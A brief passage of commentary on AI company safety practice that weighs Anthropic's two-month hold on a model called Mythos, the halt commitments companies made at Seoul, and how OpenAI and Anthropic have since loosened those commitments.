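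The critics are more persuasive about delays than about safeguards. Anthropic held Mythos back for two months and added protections that a less careful company might have skipped. Its example has probably made such protections more common, at least where they cost little. Promises to stop have also spread. The companies at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But such a promise protects the public only if the company keeps it when rivals continue, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given themselves more freedom to continue too.
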